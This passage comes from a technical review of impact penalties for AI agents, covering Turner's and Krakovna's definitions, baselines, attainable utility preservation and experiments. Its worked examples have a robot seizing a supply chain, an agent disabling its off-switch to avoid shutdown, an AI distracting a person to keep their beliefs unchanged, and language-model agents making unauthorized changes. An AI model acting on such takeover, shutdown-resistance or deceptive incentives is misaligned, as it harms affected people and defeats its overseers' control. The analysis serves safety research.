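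log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

The result holds for discounted rewards and long-run averages. It also holds for totals over a fixed number of steps, except in some one-step tasks. The prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions doesn't change it.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy conveys 20 bits. That is much less than it would take to describe the environment, which has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent transition probabilities, each of which could take any number of digits to write down. An optimal policy must therefore reflect something about the environment but can leave out most of it.

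The theorem does not directly cover Shah's case, because a uniform prior gives zero probability to the set of environments in which any transition probability is exactly zero. That set includes every deterministic world with more than one state. Still, there are only 4¹⁰ policies, so naming one conveys at most 20 bits on average. Fully describing a deterministic world of this size means specifying one of 10 next states for each of 40 state-action pairs, which takes about 133 bits if all such worlds are equally likely.

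So optimal behaviour alone doesn't imply full foresight, and Shah was right to add perfect beliefs as a separate assumption. But the result doesn't show that optimal agents lack foresight, because it concerns only what an observer can infer from the policy, and the agent may know far more than that. Harwood and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which found that an approximate model of the whole environment can be extracted from a policy that performs well at a wide range of goals. The ambitious hope for impact penalties concerns broadly capable systems, which may be closer to this case than to an agent with a single reward.

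Shah's argument also needs less than full foresight. In a deterministic world, the temporal-difference error is zero whenever the agent acts optimally and has the correct value for each state it visits. But the optimal policy alone doesn't determine even these values, because multiplying every reward by ten makes every value ten times larger without changing the policy.

### Agents that are nearly optimal

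Shah concedes that nobody will build a perfectly optimal agent. How much this should reassure a designer depends on how quickly the penalty shrinks as an agent improves.

In the supply-chain example, let p be the probability that the seizure succeeds. The attempt is worth 27p. Success brings a surprise of 27(1 − p) and failure one of −27p, so the mean size is

p × 27(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 27p = 54p(1 − p)

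The last column of the table gives the value of λ above which the robot prefers honest work, assuming the designer measures surprise against the robot's own forecast and the robot has no other way to seize the supply chain.

| Chance of success | Value of trying | Mean absolute surprise | λ needed to keep the robot at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 21.6 | 8.64 | 1.34 |
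| 0.95 | 25.65 | 2.57 | 6.1 |
| 0.99 | 26.73 | 0.53 | 31 |
| 0.999 | 26.97 | 0.05 | 315 |
| 1 | 27 | 0 | none is enough |

The penalty weakens well before the robot is perfect. If a designer set λ to 5 after testing a clumsy robot, the penalty would no longer restrain a robot with a 95% chance of success. The concession therefore helps mainly with agents that would often fail at a takeover anyway.

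Large takeovers may stay uncertain because people resist them in ways that no embedded agent can fully predict, which could keep p below 0.95 for a long time. But the penalty would then depend on people remaining unpredictable to the agent, while rewarding the agent for making them more predictable.

Turner later cast doubt on the whole framework in a warning added to his conclusions on impact measures. He wrote that the conclusions had mistakenly treated reward functions as specifying goals. In training, he wrote, a reward often works more like a learning rate for each piece of data. It strengthens or weakens the computations that produced the behaviour, and the trained system need not have the reward as its goal or even represent it.

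On this view, a proof about the agent that maximises a penalised reward is weak evidence of what a trained network will do. This limits both Shah's objection and any guarantee for a penalty that escapes it, because a penalty could be sound in theory and still produce a network that doesn't try to avoid side effects. But Shah's central complaint doesn't depend on an assumption about goals. If a penalty is zero at every step, it leaves every reward unchanged, so it can't alter what training strengthens. A penalty on absolute surprise will tend to be largest early in training, when the network's predictions are worst, and smallest once the network can predict the results of a takeover.

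## Effects on other people and the choice of baseline

In Shah's argument, the robot's own estimates never change. Krakovna replied that Turner's definition takes the point of view of the agent being affected, whereas an impact penalty is meant to limit what an AI does to other agents, especially people.

Adding people to the supply-chain example shows the difference. Suppose those who depend on the supply chain receive 1 per step while the robot is in S and nothing once it is in C. If the robot never seizes the supply chain, they receive 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If it seizes the supply chain immediately, they receive 1 on that step and nothing afterwards. People who expected the robot to keep working therefore lose 9, although the robot's own estimate stays at 27.

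Shah accepted the point. His comment had said that the problem with Turner's definition made him slightly more pessimistic about other impact penalties too. He added a note saying that Krakovna had convinced him to put less weight on intuitions from Turner's sequence because of its point of view. But he kept the argument itself and held that it also applies to people who know exactly what will happen.

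Measuring people's estimates instead of the robot's isn't enough. Suppose the people know from the start that the robot will seize the supply chain. They expect a total of 1, so their temporal-difference error when it happens is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, even though they are 9 worse off than if the robot had kept working.

### Comparing two actions instead of two moments

Krakovna also argued that the zero comes from Shah's choice of baseline. Turner's idea of a change in someone's ability to get what they want doesn't specify what to compare that ability with, or whether gains count as well as losses. Shah had compared each state with the previous one and kept the sign of the difference. Krakovna called this a nonstandard reading and gave another:

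Impact(s,a) = |E[V(s,a)] − E[V(s,∅)]|

Here V(s,a) is how well the person can do if the robot takes action a in state s, and V(s,∅) is how well they can do if it does nothing for that step, which researchers call the stepwise inaction baseline.

This difference can be nonzero even when the agent foresees everything, because the Bellman equation, which is used to prove zero surprise, doesn't require the optimal action and the no-op to have equal values. Even with the robot's own values, seizing the supply chain is worth 27 and doing nothing for a step is worth 24.3, so the formula gives 2.7, whereas the temporal-difference error was 0.

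Turner agreed with Shah about what the definition meant. Turner had offered it only as a description, so Krakovna's formula is better read as a design for a penalty than as a correction to his psychological account.

### A crowded bus and a busy road

Krakovna explained her choice of baseline with the example of a bus ride on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Compared with before the ride, you have a sore foot and have lost your wallet. To find out what the first passenger did to you, you have to imagine the same ride with that passenger doing nothing. The thief still takes your wallet, so the only difference is your sore foot.

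Krakovna thought the previous state was a natural baseline for the total effect on a person from all sources. But a penalty on that total would count the thief's actions against the AI, just as it would count rain on the doorstep. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, make the same objection to a starting-state baseline, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of experiments on the DeepMind Safety Research blog, reports such interference in a test environment called Sushi.

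In a discussion with a reader, Turner described another problem with using the current state as the baseline. An agent that is running and could avoid being switched off can achieve many things. If it lets somebody switch it off, it loses those abilities, so a penalty on changes in its own abilities would give it a strong reason to resist.

Shah answered the bus example with one about driving. If you measure the effect of other drivers against one step of inaction, you have to imagine that they all fall unconscious at the wheel. Many of them crash and you get stuck in a traffic jam. By this measure, they have a huge effect on you at every moment by continuing to drive.

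Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline had problems and was probably not the final answer. She suggested comparing with a world in which the other driver never left the garage. This is the initial inaction baseline, in which the agent has done nothing since the start. Shah replied that the roads in that world would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the effect of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. He also asked when a person's inaction should begin. A human life has no starting point as obvious as the start of a training episode.

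Krakovna and colleagues had already described the problem with driving in an earlier paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They noted that the agent is not penalized for side effects that would also happen under the no-op. If letting go of the wheel would make the car hit a cyclist, the agent is not penalized for steering into the same cyclist. They suggested following the road as a better default, but said that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

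Another possible default is to let a person decide. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can hand over any decision to a human. The proposal's reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. In a car, this would mean comparing the AI with a conscious human driver instead of an unconscious one. But Kosoy's reference point is for judging performance, and using it as a baseline for impact would require a person who could do the task.

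### What people expected the agent to do

Shah suggested using what the person expected the agent to do as the natural baseline. In the bus example, this gives the same answer as Krakovna's baseline, because passengers don't normally expect a particular stranger to step on their foot or rob them. In the driving example, it gives a more sensible answer. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no effect on them, while a driver who actually falls unconscious and causes an accident has a large one.

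Krakovna replied that this baseline is a counterfactual too, because somebody has to model how the world would have unfolded as expected. She added that it requires a lot of subjective information, which may be hard to get from people. There may not be a definite answer about what a person expected, as when she is surprised by someone's behaviour but also thinks that she should have seen it coming.

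Shah largely agreed. He had meant that baselines are counterfactuals and counterfactuals are hard, so perhaps no natural baseline exists. He offered his proposal as a prediction of what people would call impactful, and saw no clear way to turn it into code. He had no strong view on which baseline would prevent a catastrophe, though he thought the driving example still counted against stepwise inaction.

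Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) later gave people's expectations a mathematical form in *Expectation Alignment*, aiming to make AI systems satisfy them. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. Together these limit how often the agent visits those states, with later visits counting for less. The expectation that the supply-chain robot never takes over would be ({C}, =, 0).

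Mechergui and Sreedharan's work supports Krakovna's worry about getting the information. They say the primary challenge is that the set of expectations is not directly available. People may leave out states they wrongly think are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The people around the supply-chain robot might likewise never mention C. Their algorithm starts from the reward a person has written, infers what the person might have expected, and asks questions to narrow down the possibilities.

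One of their examples also shows that Shah's baseline is ambiguous. A robot can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, and so expects the robot to press the unsafe one. The baseline could be either the action the supervisor expects or the outcome the supervisor expects. If it is the action, the robot has no measured effect when it presses the unsafe switch and causes harm. If it is the outcome, the robot should press the switch that the supervisor did not expect.

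### What the robot does after the no-op

Krakovna's formula specifies one step of doing nothing, but V(s,∅) also depends on everything that happens afterwards. In the supply-chain example, the robot might do nothing for one step and then seize the supply chain. The people would then receive 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, compared with 10 if the robot never seized it.

| What the robot does after the no-op | People's total after the no-op | People's total if the robot seizes now | Measured effect of seizing | λ needed to stop the takeover |
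|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes one step later | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 18.9 |
| Never seizes | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.9 |

The last column assumes that the designer subtracts λ times the measured effect from the robot's reward once, when the robot takes over. The takeover is worth 27 and a lifetime of work is worth 10, so the penalty has to exceed 17 to make working the better option.

The smaller figure, 0.9, measures only the harm of seizing the supply chain one step sooner. It also depends on how long the designer makes each time step. If the robot made ten decisions in the time it now takes to make one, with the people's income and the discounting spread evenly over the shorter steps, the 0.9 would shrink to about 0.1, while the 9 would become about 9.4.

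If the baseline has the robot continue with its actual plan after the no-op, the penalty depends on the plan it is supposed to influence. With λ = 5, if the robot plans to seize the supply chain, the no-op only delays this by a step, so the penalty is 4.5 and the takeover is still worth 22.5. If it plans to keep working, the penalty for seizing the supply chain is 45 and the takeover is worth −18. Either plan is therefore the best choice for a robot that already has it. A robot that compares the totals for the two plans, 22.5 for the takeover and 10 for working, will pick the takeover.

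The usual solution is an inaction rollout, in which the robot does nothing on every later step. In Naiff and Goel's formula, the robot takes its action and then does nothing for τ − 1 steps, and the designer compares the result with τ steps of doing nothing. For the takeover, this gives 9 if the rollout lasts forever, about 5.5 if the designer adds up the people's income over ten steps, and 0.9 again if the designer counts only the first two. Naiff and Goel warn that the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects. They also repeat the standard objection that a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash.

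Krakovna (2020, writing as Vika) explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* why designers add rollouts to the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is in the air and will break no matter what the agent does, so a penalty based only on the next step never includes the breakage. A rollout extends the comparison until the vase lands, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

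But this does not give the agent a reason to undo what it has started. In another of Krakovna's examples, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and further on a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it will run the light and hit the pedestrian if it does nothing. The rollout penalizes the car for this collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Braking departs from that default and would probably incur a penalty.

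The same thing can happen with a takeover. Suppose the robot can start one that finishes at the end of the next step unless the robot cancels it. Starting it leaves the people with 1.9 instead of 10, so the penalty is 8.1λ. On the next step, doing nothing leaves them with 1 and cancelling leaves them with 10. Krakovna's formula uses the absolute difference, so the robot receives a further penalty of 9λ for cancelling.

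The absolute value causes trouble here because it penalizes helping people in the same way as harming them. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* also considers penalizing only decreases, in which case cancelling would add no penalty. But the robot would still have no reason to cancel, because doing so wouldn't remove the penalty it already received for starting the takeover.

The initial inaction baseline does give the robot a reason to cancel. In that baseline the robot never acted and the people receive 10, and cancelling restores that outcome. But this baseline can also reward an agent for undoing things that should stay done. Krakovna describes an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase is broken, so after collecting its reward the agent has an incentive to put the vase back on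 the belt.

Krakovna recommended the initial inaction baseline, with a task reward that prevents this behaviour. For example, the agent could receive a reward of 1 on every step that the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. The designers must then state what they want done, which is easier than listing everything they don't want damaged. This doesn't solve the problem of old changes. Naiff and Goel note that reversing something the agent did long ago can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

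### When the penalty depends on what people believe

Penalizing the robot whenever people's own estimates of their future fall would make the penalty depend on what people know. This approach might seem simpler, because it stays close to Turner's account of why things matter and needs no counterfactual. But in the supply-chain example, people who were sure that the robot would keep working expected 10 and learn that they will get 1, so their estimate falls by 9. People who had given an immediate takeover a 50% chance expected 5.5, so their estimate falls by 4.5. People who were certain of a takeover already expected 1, so their estimate does not fall. In all three cases, people end up with 1 instead of the 10 they could have had.

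If the penalty compares the outcome with what people expected just before the takeover, the robot can avoid the penalty by announcing the takeover in advance. If the penalty instead counts every fall in people's estimates, the announcement itself incurs a penalty, and the robot can minimize the total by making sure that nobody finds out.

In the comments under Turner's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), johnswentworth observed that preserving the value people *believe* they can attain leads directly to deceit. Turner agreed and gave the example of a person who is about to drive off a cliff. A smart AI sees that the person will realise this if they keep thinking. The AI distracts them because the realisation would lower their estimate of how well they can do.

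As an alternative, johnswentworth proposed preserving what people actually value instead of their expectation of it. He pointed out that this is a problem when people value things that don't exist. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts, and it's unclear what an AI would have to do in the real world to preserve it. Turner conceded that his formal definitions were not good enough to use directly as an objective.

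AI systems may also gain more control over what people believe. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that they could manipulate individuals through persuasion, and that human experts could become unable to review what the systems produce. A penalty calculated from people's beliefs would be least reliable under those conditions.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies harm that AI systems do by changing what people know or believe. It mentions an earlier proposal to reward an agent for keeping a person's beliefs stable, and cautions that this may be undesirable if the world is changing. Its method instead rewards the robot according to how well the person will actually do. This builds on *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), which added other agents' expected future returns to a robot's reward but assumed that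 everyone could see everything.

In the new version, the robot finishes its task and then the person acts. The robot's final reward includes a term proportional to V(h,s), where h is everything the person has observed and s is the true state of the world. The person acts on the basis of h, with results that depend on s. In Turner's example, a distracted driver has seen only reassuring things, but the car is heading for a cliff, so V(h,s) is low and the AI gains nothing by distracting the driver.

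Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person comes in, who hasn't seen what the robot did and can't see into closed cupboards. A robot whose objective has no term for the person leaves everything in one cupboard because that is quicker. Someone looking for the dishes then loses 7 points to extra steps, or never finishes if they only check one cupboard. A robot that takes account of the person's beliefs loses 4 points by putting each item back where the person expects it, and the person loses nothing.

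In another test, the floor is wet and the only warning is a sign. Robots that ignore the person's limited knowledge knock the sign over, and the person slips and loses 10 points. The robot that takes this limited knowledge into account walks around the sign and loses 2 points.

In the last test, a cupboard contains expired food, and a person who sees it will eat it and get sick. The considerate robot closes the cupboard so that the person never learns the food is there. This helps the person, but it does so by keeping them uninformed. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot directly penalize false beliefs, and it penalizes ignorance only when ignorance lowers the person's return.

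Klassen and colleagues' method also requires a choice of baseline. In its basic form, it rewards the robot for improving the person's situation as well as for avoiding harm. To remove the incentive to make improvements, they suggest capping the extra term at the person's expected return in the initial state. This works in the kitchen, where only the robot changes anything before the person arrives. On Krakovna's bus, the same cap would hold the robot responsible for the stolen wallet.

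The method also requires knowing what the person wants and how they will act. For the kitchen, Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, and they list learning them as an important challenge. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to avoid part of this problem by measuring people's ability to bring about any conditions they might desire, instead of guessing which ones they do desire. In 2019, a reader of Turner's post made the more general complaint that an AI that doesn't understand human values in detail can't tell which of its actions would matter to people, so it will either do nothing or make many mistakes. The reader also asked what an impact penalty would add if designers could teach an AI those values.

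## Measuring the ability to pursue other goals

A takeover of the supply chain leaves the people who depend on it worse off by 9 because they have a goal that the robot isn't pursuing. A designer can use the same effect without knowing what anybody wants. The designer picks some other goal, works out how well the robot could achieve it if it switched to that goal now, and checks whether the robot's next action changes the answer. Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures this change, and Shah named it as one of two ways a penalty could still measure something when the agent foresees everything.

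### The Bellman equation for another goal

The primary reward R is the reward for the assigned task. An auxiliary reward Rᵢ is a reward for some other goal, which the designer uses only to compute the penalty. It has optimal values of its own, and in a deterministic environment these satisfy their own Bellman equation:

Vᵢ*(s) = maxₐ [ Rᵢ(s,a) + γVᵢ*(s′) ]

The robot takes a*, the best action for R. Its temporal-difference error, computed from the auxiliary values, is

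Rᵢ(s,a*) + γVᵢ*(s′) − Vᵢ*(s) = Qᵢ*(s,a*) − Vᵢ*(s)

This is zero if a* is also a best action for Rᵢ, and negative otherwise. The proof that nothing surprises the robot requires that the agent take the maximising action, and the robot usually doesn't take the action that maximises the auxiliary goal.

Let the auxiliary reward be 1 for each step that begins in S and 0 for each step that begins in C, whatever the robot does. An agent with this goal would stay in S and collect 10. Seizing the supply chain yields 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the error is 1 − 10 = −9.

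The robot foresees all of this, but the amount of auxiliary reward it *could* collect if it changed its goal still falls. Shah therefore thought that a version of AUP that used only the primary reward would lose most of the benefit.

### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with the no-op:

PENALTY(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ*(s,a) − Qᵢ*(s,∅)|

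The sum runs over auxiliary rewards that the designer supplies. The first term is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The second is how well it could do if it first waited one step. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as much as losses.

The size of this sum is arbitrary, because multiplying an auxiliary reward by 100 multiplies the penalty by 100 and leaves the goal the same. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the agent's total ability after doing nothing:

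SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ*(s,∅)

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

With the single auxiliary reward above, doing nothing in S has an auxiliary action value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and seizing has a value of 1. The difference is 9 and the scale is 10, so seizing incurs a scaled penalty of 0.9λ. Working incurs no penalty because it leaves the robot in S, just as the no-op does. Seizing is now worth 27 − 0.9λ and a lifetime of work is still worth 10, so the robot prefers to work once λ exceeds 17 / 0.9, or about 18.9.

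Qᵢ* also assumes that the robot pursues the auxiliary goal from the no-op onward. The baseline therefore stays at 10 even if the robot intends to seize the supply chain one step later. This means the robot can't make a takeover look harmless by planning to do it anyway, as it could when the baseline followed its real plan.

In C, every auxiliary value is zero, so the scaled penalty is 0 divided by 0. Turner and colleagues require a positive scale, which the designer could ensure by adding 0.1 to the auxiliary reward in both states. This raises the scale to 11 in S and 1 in C. An agent with the altered goal would behave exactly as before, and the penalty for seizing is still 9, but the threshold for λ rises to 17 × 11 / 9, about 20.8. Turner and colleagues show that the threshold does not depend on the added constant if the scale is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action,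 because the constant then cancels.

The λ needed also depends on the size of the primary reward, because the robot is penalized for the takeover once but collects the reward from it at every later step. If acting in C gave 30 per step instead of 3, seizing would be worth 270, and λ would have to exceed 260 / 0.9, about 289. A designer who doesn't know how much reward a takeover would bring can't know which λ is large enough.

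### Goals drawn at random

The auxiliary reward in this example fits the harm so well that it looks hand-picked. Turner and colleagues mostly used random auxiliary rewards, giving each state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They argued that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce almost any kind of widget.

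In the supply-chain robot example, half of these goals give S a higher reward than C. For them, the takeover permanently destroys the better option, and the penalty is 9 times the difference between the two rewards. The other half favour C. An agent with one of those goals would seize the supply chain on the next step if it did nothing on this one, so the no-op causes only a short delay, and the penalty is 0.9 times the difference. Averaged over many random goals, the penalty is 1.65 and the scale is 6.35. The scaled penalty for the takeover is then 0.26λ, and the robot keeps working once λ exceeds about 65. The penalty therefore reflects the harm even though the goals contain no information about it, but the designer needs a λ more than three times as large.

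Permanence matters because an agent that can return to its earlier state has lost little. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that if the agent can get from one state to another in at most k steps, and back in at most k steps, then the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ) for any reward between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step and 2.71 for a change it can undo in three. If there is no way back, the difference can be as large as 10.

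Krakovna's relative reachability, an earlier measure, measures how easily the agent can reach each state and penalizes the average reduction. *Conservative Agency* treats it as a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary reward function rewards being in one particular state and only decreases count. Relative reachability avoids Shah's argument in the same way, since S becomes unreachable after the takeover no matter how well the robot predicted this. Computing it exactly requires the reachability of every state from every other, which soon becomes impractical, whereas AUP needs values only for the goals in the designer's set.

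### Five small worlds

The first experiments took place in gridworlds, which are small worlds of square cells where an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each of the five levels tempts the agent, or a badly designed penalty, into one mistake:

- In Options, the short route pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- In Damage, a person paces across the route.
- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
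- In Offset, which is Krakovna's conveyor-belt example, the agent should not put the rescued vase back.
- In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent received 1 for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not observe this penalty. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67, and compared AUP with versions that each changed part of the design.

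| Agent | What differs from full AUP | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | | none |
| Model-free AUP | compares one step ahead and learns by trial and error | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | compares with the start of the episode | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | compares with never having acted | Offset |
| Decrease-only AUP | ignores gains in ability | Correction |
| Relative reachability | measures reachable states, ignores gains, compares with never having acted | Correction, Offset |
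| Ordinary learner | has no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

In these experiments, the penalty changed what the full AUP agent did, even though the agent met the assumptions of Shah's argument almost exactly within its planning horizon. The worlds were deterministic, and the agent was a planner with a perfect model that chose the best plan over nine steps. It departed from the assumptions only in using auxiliary values that another agent had learned.

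The correction example shows why the comparison has to extend beyond one step. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that the agent is still running. Disabling the switch now gives the agent 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting for a step gives it 249, because an agent with this goal would disable the switch on its next move, so the measured difference is only 1. The full version uses an inaction rollout that runs past the shutdown, which raises the difference to about 250. A longer wait wouldn't help with the random goals that favour C, because the robot can still seize the supply chain however long it waits.

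The agent penalized only for decreases in its ability to pursue other goals disabled its off-switch for another reason. Staying on leaves it more able to pursue nearly any goal than shutting down does, and this version doesn't penalize increases.

Five random auxiliary goals were enough in the Options level. But raising λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing any level in which reaching the goal ended the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ and the reward for success is 1 − λ. The levels were also tiny, each with dozens of states and one possible side effect, and the researchers wrote the Correction level themselves.

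### One random goal in a large world

The 2020 study extended AUP to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. SafeLife has billions of states, and some levels include random events. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns it may destroy along the way. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

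Learning a separate random reward for each of billions of states would be impossible, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward. They let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as that reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to learn the action values for this reward, then trained the agent on the penalized reward for 3.9 million steps while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty.

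| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Agents with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start of the level, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks. They also earned less reward, and in the task with random events they usually earned none.

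The researchers could not fully explain their success. The tiny Options level had needed about five auxiliary goals, yet in SafeLife one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly. They suspected that wrecking a pattern lowers the agent's ability to achieve nearly every goal, so measuring any one goal would be enough to detect the damage. They also suspected that the penalty was guiding the agent towards its task, since the agent sometimes learned faster with the penalty than without it. If so, part of the improvement may have come from easier training rather than preserved options.

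The researchers tested the agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting beat PPO for each number of levels. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

### Penalties for language-model agents

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviewed these methods and concluded that the baseline, the measure of difference and the strength of the penalty were all hard to choose in practice. It also identified fundamental problems that no method at the time addressed. Direct tests of AUP on newer systems seem to be rare, and later researchers have mostly borrowed parts of it. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the comparison with a single step of inaction, but takes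 its values from situations the agent imagines and aims to penalize only harmful changes.

The closest test on language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They object that AUP requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will do harm. Their method keeps the shape of the penalty and replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers:

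Δ(s,a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s,a) − qᵢ(s,a₀)|

Here qᵢ is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default. The method also adds η(ℓ − α) to λ after every step, where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a harmless step, so it settles where about one step in ten is a violation.

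Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. The default was whichever option had the fewest violations. In ten runs of one game, the unpenalized player had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a 10% target, the rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5.

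These results support a penalty on departures from a cautious default. They provide little evidence about attainable utility, because the overseers rated the ethics of each choice and nobody computed how well the player could pursue other goals. Adjusting λ also depends on seeing violations and reacting to them, but a robot would seize the supply chain only once. Overman and Bayati say that the method works less well for rare catastrophes.

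Language-model agents cause side effects often enough to need some remedy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked whether they made changes the user had not authorized. They did in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% of all runs. The most common trap was an ambiguous request, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. The models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of such cases, despite an instruction to ask.

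AUP would probably miss many of these mistakes. An agent that forwards the wrong email can still pursue almost any goal of its own just as well, so its auxiliary values hardly change. Turner and colleagues warned after the SafeLife study that an agent's distant effects might not show up in those values. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the future options AUP protects are the agent's own, and it places a constraint on harm to others ahead of the agent's objective.

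Other work specifies the harms directly. *RLVP* (2026) trains language models with a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for harmful steps that a program can verify, such as deleting a database. On a benchmark of real shell commands, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model tested rarely finished its tasks with or without the penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions, and labels that providers can use to mark tools as destructive. Like AUP, these methods target irreversible damage, but somebody has to list the dangerous actions in advance, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

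### A goal that the agent learns later

AUP adds a preference for keeping other goals achievable. Turner and colleagues' *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* describes a situation in which an optimal agent would have that preference even if nobody added it. The agent sees the whole state of the world but doesn't know its true reward. A person knows it and reveals it at some later step t. Until then the agent has only a probability for each possible reward, and afterwards it acts optimally for the true one.

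The agent's expected total then has two parts:

E[ r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + ⋯ + γᵗ⁻¹r̄ₜ₋₁ ] + E[ γᵗ V_R*(sₜ) ]

Each r̄ is the reward at that step, averaged over the possible goals. The last term is how well the agent can do from the state it is in when the person speaks, also averaged over the possible goals. An agent that ruins its prospects for a plausible goal lowers this term, so no separate penalty is needed.

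We can put the supply-chain robot in this position. It assigns probability one half to its task reward and one half to the earlier auxiliary reward, which gives 1 for each step in S. After one step, the person will say which reward is right.

| First action | Total if the task reward is right | Total if the other reward is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize | 27 | 1 | 14 |
| Work | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 17.65 |

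The robot works while it waits to hear which reward is right. It would seize the supply chain immediately only if it were more than 84% sure of the task reward, because it loses 1.7 by waiting if the task reward is right and 9 by seizing if the other reward is right.

Shah's argument doesn't apply here because the robot can predict every movement of goods and machines without knowing what the person will say. When the person speaks, the robot's estimate of its total reward changes from 17.65 to either 25.3 or 10. These surprises cancel on average, as they must for any well-calibrated agent, but the robot is cautious because it might need S later, not because the surprises are penalized.

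The robot waits only if it has a high enough chance of hearing the truth soon. If the person has a fixed probability p of speaking at each step, waiting in S is worth (1 + 16.65p) / (0.1 + 0.9p), which exceeds 14 only when p is above about 10%. If the person never speaks, waiting is worth 10, so the robot takes over.

For a fixed p, Turner and colleagues prove that the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary one with the reward

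(1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V_R*(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ, where R̄ is the average of the possible rewards. Dividing by 1 − p gives attainable utility a weight of p / (1 − p) relative to the average reward, which is the role λ plays in AUP. The weight is 0.11 when p is 10% and 1 when p is 50%, so an agent that expects an early correction should be more careful to keep its options open.

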